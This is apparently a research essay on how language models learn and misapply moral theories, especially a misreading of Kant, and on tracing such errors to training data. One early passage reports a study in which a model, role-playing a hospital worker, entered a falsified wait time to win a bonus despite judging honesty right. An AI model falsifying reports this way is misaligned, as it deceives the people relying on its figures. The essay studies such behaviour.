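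Developers could include questions about Kant in post-training, but they would need a reliable way to grade the answers. *MET* (2026), which describes a method for prompting models to reason from moral theories, notes that training them to do so lacks verifiable signals. A program can't check whether an answer gives Kant's reason or the student's as easily as it can check a sum.

A model can even act against its own judgment. Reblitz-Richardson (2026) tested this in *Principled Under Pressure* with 248 scenarios in which someone can gain by breaking a moral norm. In one, Dana works in a hospital office and has to report an average emergency wait of 38 minutes. Entering 29 would win the hospital a bonus that pays for three jobs, including Dana's. The model judges what Dana should do in one conversation and acts as Dana in another. A version of Olmo 3 with 7 billion parameters judged the honest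 entry right but entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts. It acted against its own judgment in about one in five of the scenarios that qualified for the analysis, more often than it did without the pressure.

Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed a similar gap. The test detected no gap in Tulu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI built from the same base model. Since the two models share their pretraining, the difference must come from post-training.

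When Reblitz-Richardson had the Olmo and Llama models reason about the stakes before acting, the models followed their own judgments more often. But the reasoning mainly moved them toward whatever rule the scenario stated. Olmo 3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B moved toward a written rule even when following it harmed someone who wasn't present. If larger models behave the same way, more reasoning might make a model apply a misread theory more faithfully. A company whose instructions summarize Kant as "ask what would happen if everyone did it" could still get the false deadline even if the model reasoned carefully and at length.

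### Training a model on a theory

Written principles can also name a theory outright. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested what a model learns from answers based on such a theory. They wrote four constitutions, or lists of principles: one deontological, one consequentialist, one based on Aristotle's ethics, and one for an assistant that defers to humans. They started with Mistral-7B, a small open model, and trained it to be helpful but gave it no safety training.

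For each constitution, a larger model criticized and rewrote answers to harmful requests until the answers fitted the principles. Del Pinal and colleagues then trained the small model on 500 of these answers and 500 ordinary helpful ones. In the broad condition, the harmful requests covered many subjects, from weapons to misinformation. In one narrow condition they covered only harassment, and in the other only illegal acts.

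The starting model gave harmful answers to 92.1 percent of 240 test requests. After broad training, the rate was between 4.4 and 15.8 percent, depending on the constitution. One training request asked how to ruin a coworker's reputation. The rewritten answers for all four constitutions were refusals, but for different reasons. The consequentialist refusal was based on bad outcomes, for example, and the deontological one on duty and the wrong of using people as means. On requests like this, a model can learn to refuse from any of the theories.

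To test whether the models had also taken on the theories, Del Pinal and colleagues asked them whether they would endorse various moral statements. The training data contained nothing similar. Claude Sonnet 4 classified each response as agreeing with the theory, disagreeing with it, or unclear. About half the statements contradicted the theory, so rejecting one of those counted as agreeing with the theory.

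| Training answers | Agreement with deontology | Agreement with utilitarianism | Agreement with virtue ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 63% | 61% | 93% |
| Deontological, broad | 63% | 16% | 80% |
| Deontological, harassment | 96% | 35% | 89% |
| Deontological, illegal acts | 94% | 60% | 96% |
| Consequentialist, broad | 13% | 82% | 72% |
| Consequentialist, harassment | 32% | 84% | 76% |
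| Consequentialist, illegal acts | 56% | 75% | 86% |
| Virtue-ethical, broad | 69% | 59% | 90% |
| Virtue-ethical, harassment | 65% | 47% | 95% |
| Virtue-ethical, illegal acts | 60% | 69% | 91% |

Training on five hundred refusals phrased in consequentialist terms was enough to make a model disagree with most deontological statements. Narrow deontological training raised agreement with deontology by more than 30 points, while broad training didn't raise it at all. Explicit disagreement fell from 26 to 12 percent after broad training, but the share of unclear responses rose from 11 to 25 percent. The virtue-ethical results are weak evidence about the effect of training, because the starting model already agreed with virtue-ethical statements 93 percent of the time.

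These rates probably don't measure a grasp of the theories. One of the deontological statements is "I have a duty to uphold justice and honesty in my actions", which Mill could accept, since he defends a rule against lying. One of the utilitarian statements says that the speaker should try to make as many people happy as possible. This is close to the slogan about the greatest number, and it doesn't settle whether nine neighbors may have nightly fireworks at the expense of the tenth. One of the consequentialist models endorsed the statement and added that it aimed at "the greatest good for the greatest number".

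Claude, the classifier, also seems to have treated reasons inconsistently. Both the consequentialist and the deontological model endorsed a statement about perfecting one's character, the first because good character leads to good outcomes and the second because of moral duty. Claude counted only the deontological model's answer as agreement with virtue ethics, though neither model gave Aristotle's reason.

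Del Pinal and colleagues describe the deontological constitution as a basic version of Kantian ethics, but it doesn't include Kant's universal law test. Its ten articles cover matters such as special obligations, the difference between doing harm and allowing it, and principles that nobody could reasonably reject. It correctly forbids using people "merely" as means. Its examples of forbidden acts are murder, torture, coercion and intentional harm to innocents, which don't include a harmless lie about a deadline. A model could follow every article and still reproduce the student's account of the lying promise.

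A better test would be the statement that a lying promise is wrong in the town that is happier without credit. Someone who has only replaced "bad results" with the word "duty" might not agree.

### Philosophy Bench

The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* reports on Philosophy Bench, a test by Benedict Brady that puts models in 100 everyday situations with an ethical conflict. In one, a vice president of sales demands confidential customer data before a deadline, and in another, a doctor wants to bypass the rules to enroll a minor in a cancer study. Three models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) grade each response by majority vote, mainly on whether it leans toward duties or outcomes.

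Claude models were the most deontological. Opus 4.7 complied with only 24 percent of the requests that would violate a deontological principle. xAI's Grok 4.2 was the most consequentialist and carried out requests that other models refused. The GPT-5 models made the fewest outright mistakes (12.8 percent) but mostly avoided moral language and relied on what the user wanted. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its behavior the most when instructed to reason in a deontological or consequentialist way. All of these models have since had successors.

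The differences are consistent with the effects of post-training. Anthropic's written principles for Claude set a standard of honesty well above that of ordinary human ethics, and Claude differed most from the other models on honesty. But a developer can train a model to be honest without mentioning Kant, so a "deontological" score doesn't show how the model would describe Kant's views.

The "consequentialist" label is even less informative. According to The Decoder, Grok complied with requests with little moral reflection. A utilitarian asked to hand over customer data would have to consider the harm to customers and the loss of trust in the company, and would often refuse. If compliance counts as consequentialism, the test reduces the theory to something close to the crude slogan that the ends justify the means, which The Decoder uses to explain the term.

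Instructions to think deontologically made models much more skeptical of consequentialist arguments, while consequentialist instructions had a weaker effect in the other direction. This may be because prohibitions are easy to apply. A model told to respect duties can reject an argument from good results without checking it, but a model told to maximize good results still has reason to keep most promises and avoid most lies. Post-training may also have made all of these models reluctant to deceive, so that deontological instructions reinforce an existing tendency and consequentialist ones work against it.

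Whatever the explanation, the result means that naming a theory in the instructions can change how a model reasons, so a misreading of that theory could make its decisions worse. Researchers could measure this by running Brady's test with two versions of a Kantian instruction, one with the correct account of the universal law test and one with the student's, and counting the scenarios in which the decision changes.

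### Finding a better option

People often handle a moral conflict by finding an option that nobody offered them. Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, asked people and models to do this. The people were graduate students or had graduate degrees. For each dilemma, the writers proposed one compromise and one alternative that changed the terms of the conflict, each in about 25 words or fewer.

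Philosophy specialists then rated a sample of the proposals on checklists for three theories. A proposal earned a full point for each criterion it met and half a point for meeting it "a bit". The scores are percentages:

| Checklist | People | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen 3.5 122B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | 76.9 | 92.6 | 89.5 | 88.5 |
| Utilitarianism | 73.8 | 85.0 | 77.1 | 80.9 |
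| Virtue ethics | 72.7 | 89.1 | 81.4 | 83.2 |

All three models scored higher than the human writers on every checklist, although the proposal prompts didn't mention any of the theories. But the models' proposals were not always more practical. In head-to-head comparisons of proposals that changed the terms of the conflict, GPT-5's won on feasibility 43.8 percent of the time and the human ones won 43.0 percent.

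The "universalizability" item on the deontology checklist tests whether a proposal avoids making an exception for oneself and would still be acceptable to someone in a disadvantaged position. This is closer to the Golden Rule than to Kant's test, because the standard is what a person could accept rather than whether a plan would defeat itself. GPT-5 scored 91 percent on this item and the human writers 73 percent, but neither figure measures an understanding of the lying promise. The virtue ethics checklist is more faithful to its source. Its standard for moderation is the right degree in the particular situation, and it explicitly rules out a "mechanical midpoint".

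In the deadline case, a good proposal would be for the manager to announce the real date, explain why late forms cause trouble and ask for the forms by Friday. A model could suggest this whether it had learned an accurate account of Kant, a mistaken one or none at all. In each case it would do well on Choi and colleagues' deontology checklist, and the manager would probably get her forms.

### Knowledge and practice in medical ethics

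*PrinciplismQA* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measures knowledge and judgment separately. It covers principlism, an approach to medical ethics in which doctors weigh four principles: respecting patients' choices, doing good, avoiding harm and being fair. It tests knowledge with 2,182 multiple-choice questions based on textbooks, and judgment with 1,466 open questions based on cases in the *AMA Journal of Ethics*. Because a case may have several defensible answers, a language model grades each open response against an expert-reviewed list of considerations, giving full credit for each one covered and half credit for each one partly covered.

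| Model | Knowledge | Practice |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 74.4 | 80.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 74.7 | 70.8 |
| Qwen-Plus | 70.0 | 73.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 69.8 | 53.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 69.7 | 55.6 |
| Gemma3-27B | 65.5 | 40.1 |

Qwen-Plus and Qwen2.5-72B score about equally on knowledge of the principles, but their practice scores differ by almost 20 points. GPT-4.1 scores slightly higher than o3 on knowledge and 10 points lower on the cases, so knowledge of the principles isn't enough to judge cases well. It is still relevant, because the two scores have a correlation of about 0.78 across the 16 general-purpose entries in the published results. General ability could account for much of that correlation, since stronger models tend to do better on any test.

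The two scores also use different scales, so o3's higher practice score doesn't mean that its judgment is better than its knowledge. Hong and colleagues tried to remove questions that o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had answered correctly, which may have lowered those two models' knowledge scores. Principlism also gives doctors a list of things to consider, while Kant and Mill try to explain why an action is right or wrong. A model applying principlism can overlook a principle on the list, but it has less opportunity than with Kant's or Mill's theory to reach the right verdict for a reason the theory rejects.

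### Does good judgment need a theory?

Most people keep promises and comfort their friends without having read any moral philosophy. If they can judge well without a theory, a model presumably can too, and its mistakes about Kant would matter only when it discusses philosophy. *Benchmarking agents* describes a model called Delphi that learned from a large collection of everyday moral judgments rather than from general principles.

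Some evidence supports this view. MINT Lab's research review, *Language Model Moral Competence*, describes a 2024 study that compared the abstract values people and models endorse with their judgments of concrete cases. Abstract values accounted for 17 to 38 percent of the variation in people's judgments, and 1 to 10 percent in GPT-4's and Claude 2.1's. According to *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), Aharoni and colleagues found that people rated models' advice on real dilemmas higher than professional ethicists' advice. These ratings don't show that the advice was correct, but they suggest that people value models' advice even without better moral theory behind it.

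A model may also bring in moral theory only after it has decided. According to MINT Lab's summary, Samway and colleagues gave more than 50 models 640 versions of the trolley problem, in which saving some people means letting others die. The models gave more deontological reasons when they reasoned before answering, and more consequentialist ones when they explained an answer afterward. If the later explanation didn't produce the decision, correcting what it says about Kant would not change the decision.

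The objection is strongest for everyday advice, but some users ask for a theory by name. A hospital committee might want a Kantian analysis of a consent form, and a novelist might need a character who reasons like a utilitarian. An answer that misstates the theory is wrong for these users, even if it is otherwise sensible. Similarly, a tutor that says Kant condemns breaking promises because it would make society unhappy gives the student a false belief about Kant, even if neither of them would ever break a promise.

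How much the misreading matters therefore depends heavily on how the model is used. Suppose a model gives the student's version in 30 percent of the answers in which it reasons from Kant, and the misreading changes the advice in a tenth of those. The advice would then change in 3 percent of the answers that reason from Kant. If one request for advice in a thousand calls for Kantian reasoning, the misreading would change the advice in 3 of every 100,000 requests. But a model used as a tutor, with the same error rate, would teach the mistake to 30 percent of the students who ask about the lying promise. These numbers are hypothetical, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones.

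Theory can also correct common opinion. *Benchmarking agents* describes John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, in which people sometimes revise a theory to fit their considered judgments and sometimes give up a widely held judgment because it conflicts with justice. A model trained only on popular judgments would have little basis for criticizing a popular injustice. But a misread theory corrects opinion poorly. For example, if a model treats utilitarianism as a rule to follow the majority, it will endorse the majority's view even when utilitarianism gives grounds to object.

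Finally, developers may refer to a theory in the written principles that guide a model. An instruction to "act as a Kantian" doesn't specify what that involves, so the model may use the student's version of the theory. Developers can avoid much of this risk by writing out what they want, such as "Don't deceive people, even when the deception would harm no one." A model could follow that instruction and refuse to write the false deadline even if it had no information about Kant.

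## Tracing errors to training text

Suppose a model answers a question about the lying promise by saying, "Kant thinks the promise is wrong because if everyone made promises like that, trust would break down and we would all be worse off." This answer has at least six possible explanations, and each leads to different expectations about what else the model will do. Training on student essays is an obvious one, since the Sacramento student made the same mistake.

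| Possible cause | What to expect if it is the main one |
|---|---|
| Ethics coursework | The mistake is more common when the question sounds like homework, and rarer in models trained without the flawed essays |
| Simplified textbooks and encyclopedias | The mistake is just as common in models trained without coursework |
| Popular journalism | The mistake is more common in answers about lying politicians than in answers about the *Groundwork* |
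| A scholarly reading | The model can name a critic such as Mill and state Kant's own argument separately |
| Post-training that rewards short, balanced answers | The base model prefers the right reason, and so does the finished model when it has room to explain |
| A grading mistake | A second grader who knows Kant finds an acceptable reading in the answer |

Several of these causes can operate at once. For example, a student may copy the mistake from a textbook, and a model may learn it from both the textbook and the student's writing. The last two causes are the easiest to check. A second person can grade the answer, and a tester can ask for a longer explanation and then pose the case of the town that is happier without credit. If the model replies that Kant would still forbid the promise because nobody could get a loan that way, its first answer was careless rather than misinformed. If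 its explanation still relies on unhappiness, the next step is to look at the training data.

### Searching for matching phrases

When a model's training data are public, a researcher can search them for the words of the model's answer. Infini-gram, a search engine for very large text collections, sorts every position in a corpus alphabetically by the text that follows it. It can then look up a phrase of any length in the sorted list without reading through the whole corpus.

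Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, used infini-gram to build a tool that compares a model's answer with all of its training data, including the post-training data. For the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, a predecessor of Olmo 3, that means 3.2 billion documents. The search takes about 4.5 seconds per answer and has four main steps:

1. From each position in the answer, the tool finds the longest phrase that occurs word for word in the training data. A phrase can't continue past the end of a sentence.
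2. It multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each phrase and keeps the phrases with the lowest products, which tend to be long or contain rare words. It keeps about one phrase for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each phrase.
4. It merges overlapping phrases and ranks the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the question and answer.

The answer about Kant is about 26 tokens long, so the tool would keep two phrases. If those were "trust would break down" and "we would all be worse off", many of the matching pages could be about marriage or trade.

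A match proves that the phrase was in the training data, but Liu and colleagues warn against concluding that the document caused the answer. The document's author may even have been arguing against the misreading.

Finding no match doesn't rule out student writing as the source either, because students may have made the same mistake in other words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. For snippets longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points lower than another method at ranking the true source, because every new name interrupts a match. Paraphrasing an essay interrupts matches in a similar way. The Sacramento student's mistake also takes several sentences to develop, so no single match could contain all of it.

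The closest result on ethics is in *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which applied this method to 26,382 English answers that OLMo 2 gave to moral questions. Only about 3.1 percent of the tokens in the answers matched the retrieved text, and the overlap was almost the same for correct and incorrect answers. Farid and colleagues conclude that the model generalizes from many texts rather than copying its judgments. The true overlap is probably higher, since the tool discards more ordinary phrases before the count, and even an accurate count would miss borrowed ideas that the model expressed in new words.

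A chapter on ethical decision-making in an open management textbook had the most matches (10,923), followed by a debate.org page on whether utilitarianism is better than its rivals (10,278). The top ten also included several pages from a pastor's blog, a post on consequentialism from the forum LessWrong, and an introduction to feminist ethics on a religious-studies site. Only the introduction to feminist ethics looks like coursework, though students may have written the debate. A page can match thousands of answers that share one stock phrase, so this ranking doesn't measure how much the model learned from each page.

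Of the documents retrieved for English answers, 96.4 percent came from pretraining and 2.8 percent from post-training. Post-training supplied only 1.7 million of the 3.2 billion documents in the data, or about 0.05 percent, so its share of the retrieved documents was roughly 50 times its share of the data. Post-training could strongly affect how the model discusses ethics. The high retrieval rate could also result from similar formatting, since, as Farid and colleagues point out, post-training data contain many step-by-step explanations that resemble the model's answers.

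### Estimating a document's influence

To find out whether an essay caused an answer, a researcher could delete the essay, retrain the model and compare the answers. Retraining once for each of billions of documents is impractical. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining.

The method uses gradients, which describe how a small change in each of the model's parameters would affect its loss on a given text. For a training document *z* and an answer *a*, the estimated influence is

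*I*(*z*, *a*) = ∇*L*(*a*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*),

where ∇*L* is the gradient of the loss, and *H* describes how the gradient of the average training loss itself changes as the parameters change. A positive score means that training on *z* made *a* more likely. *H* has as many rows and columns as the model has parameters, so researchers have to approximate it.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues applied the method to two Cohere models in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). They gave each model 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest, and 40 simple math problems. For each answer, they ranked 5 million pretraining passages by influence and searched the top 500 for the answer itself.

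| Questions | Answer found, 7-billion-parameter model | Answer found, 35-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 55% | 30% |
| Math | 7.4% | 0% |

For the math problems, the influential passages often showed how to solve the same kind of problem with different numbers. A passage that influenced the answer to one question about the slope of a line tended to influence the answers to the others. Answers to different factual questions mostly depended on different passages.

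A model could learn the misreading of Kant as a specific claim or as a general procedure. If it has stored the claim that "Kant forbids lying because society would suffer", pages about Kant should most influence its answer about lying, and student essays could be among them. But it may instead have learned to ask what would happen to society if everyone did the same. It could have picked that up from many texts that never mention Kant, such as a parent's advice about littering, and removing coursework would then make little difference. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by checking whether the passages that influence the answer about lying also influence the model's answers about theft and littering.

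A random sample of 5 million passages would be too small for this. If one passage in 800,000 contained the mistake, as in the middle estimate for *Essential-Web*, the sample would include only about six passages with it. Researchers would have to add every page they could find on the lying promise.

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) describes a method that ranks the text in a 160-billion-token corpus by its estimated influence on an 8-billion-parameter model's answers. The method was better than the others tested at finding text that influenced the answers, but ordinary keyword search was better at finding text that stated the relevant fact. Some influential text only made certain names or types of answer more likely. In the same way, a page could influence the answer about Kant just by making "society" a likely word after "if everyone".

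*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by comparing two answers that differ only in the point at issue, subtracting a document's influence on one from its influence on the other. For example, one answer about Kant could end "because the man could no longer get his loan" and the other "because society would be worse off". If a page makes all talk of Kant and promises more likely, it raises both scores, so most of its effect cancels out.

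Sindlinger and colleagues also tested influence functions by retraining. They trained small models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the text that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. They then checked whether influence functions, applied to the model trained on everything, picked out the removed text. On average, the top-ranked text was relevant, but it didn't always contain the pattern or fact.

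Influence functions estimate the effect of removing one document at a time. If 10,000 essays make the same mistake, removing one changes almost nothing, but removing them all might correct the model. Coursework as a whole could therefore have a large effect even if each essay has a low influence score.

### Comparing a model before and after post-training

Olmo 3's developers released its base model and the versions from later training stages, so researchers can check when a mistake appears. A researcher could give each version the words "Kant thinks the lying promise is wrong because" and compare the probabilities of the correct ending and the mistaken one about an unhappy society. If the mistaken ending is already more probable in the base model, post-training didn't introduce the mistake. If it becomes more probable only after the model is trained to imitate example answers, those examples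 are the likely cause. Neither result would show whether the mistake came from coursework or textbooks, since the pretraining data contain both.

The nearest published comparison is about politics. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, compared the political stances in the training data of Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia with the models' own stances on eight issues, such as migration and welfare. To measure a model's stance, they collected 2,160 answers to each of 239 policy statements, varying the wording and instructions. The stances in the data and in the models correlated at 0.88. This relationship was present in most base models and persisted through post-training.

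This fits the idea that models acquire their views in pretraining but doesn't establish it. The three pretraining corpora contain similar stances, so a model's views might correlate almost as well with a corpus it never trained on. For Olmo 3, left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in both the pretraining and the post-training data, so a stance that persists through post-training may have support from both stages. The web's mistake about Kant could also have support from both if the example answers in post-training repeat it.

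### Models trained on openly licensed text

Some developers avoid most of the web for copyright reasons, so their models can be compared with models trained on the wider web. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) describe training two 7-billion-parameter models, called Comma, on a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text. They took general web pages only from sites whose text carries an open license. They checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand and kept 537. Few essay-sharing sites would qualify, and personal blogs are scarce in the collection.

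But the collection still has several sources that could include coursework or simplified accounts of Kant:

| Source | Share of Comma's training text | Possible writing on Kant |
|---|---|---|
| Research papers | 27.4% | Philosophy papers, of which there are 27,518 among about 6 million papers |
| Stack Exchange | 13.5% | Answers from its philosophy forum |
| Openly licensed web pages | 8.7% | Some course pages and class blogs |
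| Wikipedia and its sister sites | 8.6% | Encyclopedia articles and Wikiversity course notes |
| LibreTexts | 0.5% | Open textbooks |
| Project Gutenberg | 0.5% | Old translations of Kant, and Mill's criticism of him |

LibreTexts also publishes the textbook page that objects to lying on the grounds that we could never trust anyone. If that page has a suitable license, Kandpal and colleagues may have trained Comma on it six times, since they repeated the LibreTexts material that often. They don't report how much coursework the collection contains.

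Common Corpus (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2026) has about 2 trillion tokens and no general web crawl. Langlais and colleagues compared it with the 1,000 largest sites in FineWeb and found that less than 2 percent of the pages overlapped. But it includes theses, Stack Exchange and Wikipedia, and they give no count of coursework. It also differs from ordinary web corpora in its many old books and newspapers and its large amount of non-English text. The larger of the two models they trained on it has only 1.2 billion parameters, so it may not explain Kant coherently.

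If Comma outperformed a model trained on the web, these differences would make the result hard to interpret. When Kandpal and colleagues trained identical small models on several collections, the one trained on Comma's data did best on two tests of academic knowledge, while the one trained on FineWeb did best on most of the other tests. If Comma explained Kant better, the reason could be that its training data contains fewer student essays or more research papers.

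A poor performance by the first Comma model would be more informative. It is comparable in size and amount of training text to Meta's original 7-billion-parameter Llama, which trained on ordinary web text. If both models blamed the unhappy society equally often, then textbooks, encyclopedias or everyday talk about lying would be enough to produce the mistake, without a large supply of web coursework.

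### A controlled experiment

To isolate the effect of coursework, researchers could train matched models on three versions of one corpus:

- **As found:** the coursework stays unchanged.
- **Corrected:** people who know the theories rewrite only the mistaken passages.
- **Removed:** coursework on another subject, such as history, replaces the ethics coursework, so the amount of student writing stays the same.

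Comparing the first two versions measures the effect of the errors, because the essays keep the same length, style and subject. Comparing the corrected and removed versions shows how much models learn from accurate coursework. With a larger budget, the researchers could add a version in which they correct the textbooks instead.

Kandpal and colleagues trained their small models on 28 billion tokens. A random sample of *Essential-Web* that size would have about 28 million pages, but by the middle estimate only about 34 would contain the mistake, so finding no effect would be unsurprising. The researchers could instead include all of the corpus's ethics pages, which by the same estimate have about 12 billion tokens, and fill the rest with other text. The sample would then contain all 29,500 flawed pages and keep the corpus's ratio of coursework to other writing on ethics. The models would be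 trained on far more ethics text than usual, but this would be true of all three groups.

The researchers would then present the diagnostic questions in many wordings, half in the style of homework and half in the style of a journal. Small models may write poor answers, so it would be safer to compare the probabilities of two prepared endings of equal length, one with Kant's reason and one with the student's. The main measure would be the share of questions on which the model gives the student's ending the higher probability.

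| If this view is right | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Coursework teaches the mistake | Most common as found, and less common after correction or removal, especially on homework-style questions |
| Other sources teach it | About equally common in all three versions |
| Students' errors wash out | Rare in all three versions |
| Coursework mainly teaches the theory | More common after removal than in either of the other versions |
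| Post-training introduces it | Rare in all three base models, but common after they receive the same post-training |

A model trained without student coursework may still learn some of what that coursework contains. Sindlinger and colleagues cite an experiment in which Misra and Mahowald removed an unusual construction (as in "a beautiful five days") from a model's training data, and the model still learned it from related phrases. Likewise, a model that has never seen the misreading of Kant could assemble it from "Kant opposed lying" and "lying destroys trust".

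The number of runs depends on how much results vary between models trained on the same corpus with different random starting points and orderings of the text. Let σ be the standard deviation between runs and δ the true difference between two versions. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, each version needs roughly

*n* = 15.7σ²/δ²

runs, plus one or two when *n* is small. Nobody has measured σ for questions about Kant. If it were 4 percentage points, the requirements would be:

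| True difference | Runs per version | Runs for all three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 4 | 12 |
| 5 points | 12 | 36 |
| 2 points | 64 | 192 |

Thirty-six runs would be about half the number Penedo and colleagues needed to choose their filters. About five pilot runs on the unchanged corpus would give a first estimate of σ. Asking each model more questions would measure its preference more precisely but wouldn't replace additional runs, because the same random variation in training affects all of a model's answers.

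### From small models to large ones

A clear result in small models might not hold for large ones. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* reports that as models and their training data grew, the text that influenced an answer more often stated the relevant fact. A small model might therefore get its account of Kant from general talk about lying and trust, while a large one relies on pages about Kant. An experiment on small models would then underestimate the effect of coursework on large ones.

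It could also overestimate the effect, since a larger model may recognize scholarly sources better or avoid the mistake by reasoning. Even if 36 small models all repeated the student's mistake, a larger model might not.

Researchers could repeat the experiment with models of two or three sizes to see whether the effect grows or shrinks. They could also use the small models to test influence functions. If retraining shows that coursework matters, and influence functions rank the same essays highly, researchers would have some reason to trust the method on a model too large to retrain. But Sindlinger and colleagues found that the kind of text the method picks out varies with model size, so researchers would still need at least one check on a larger model.
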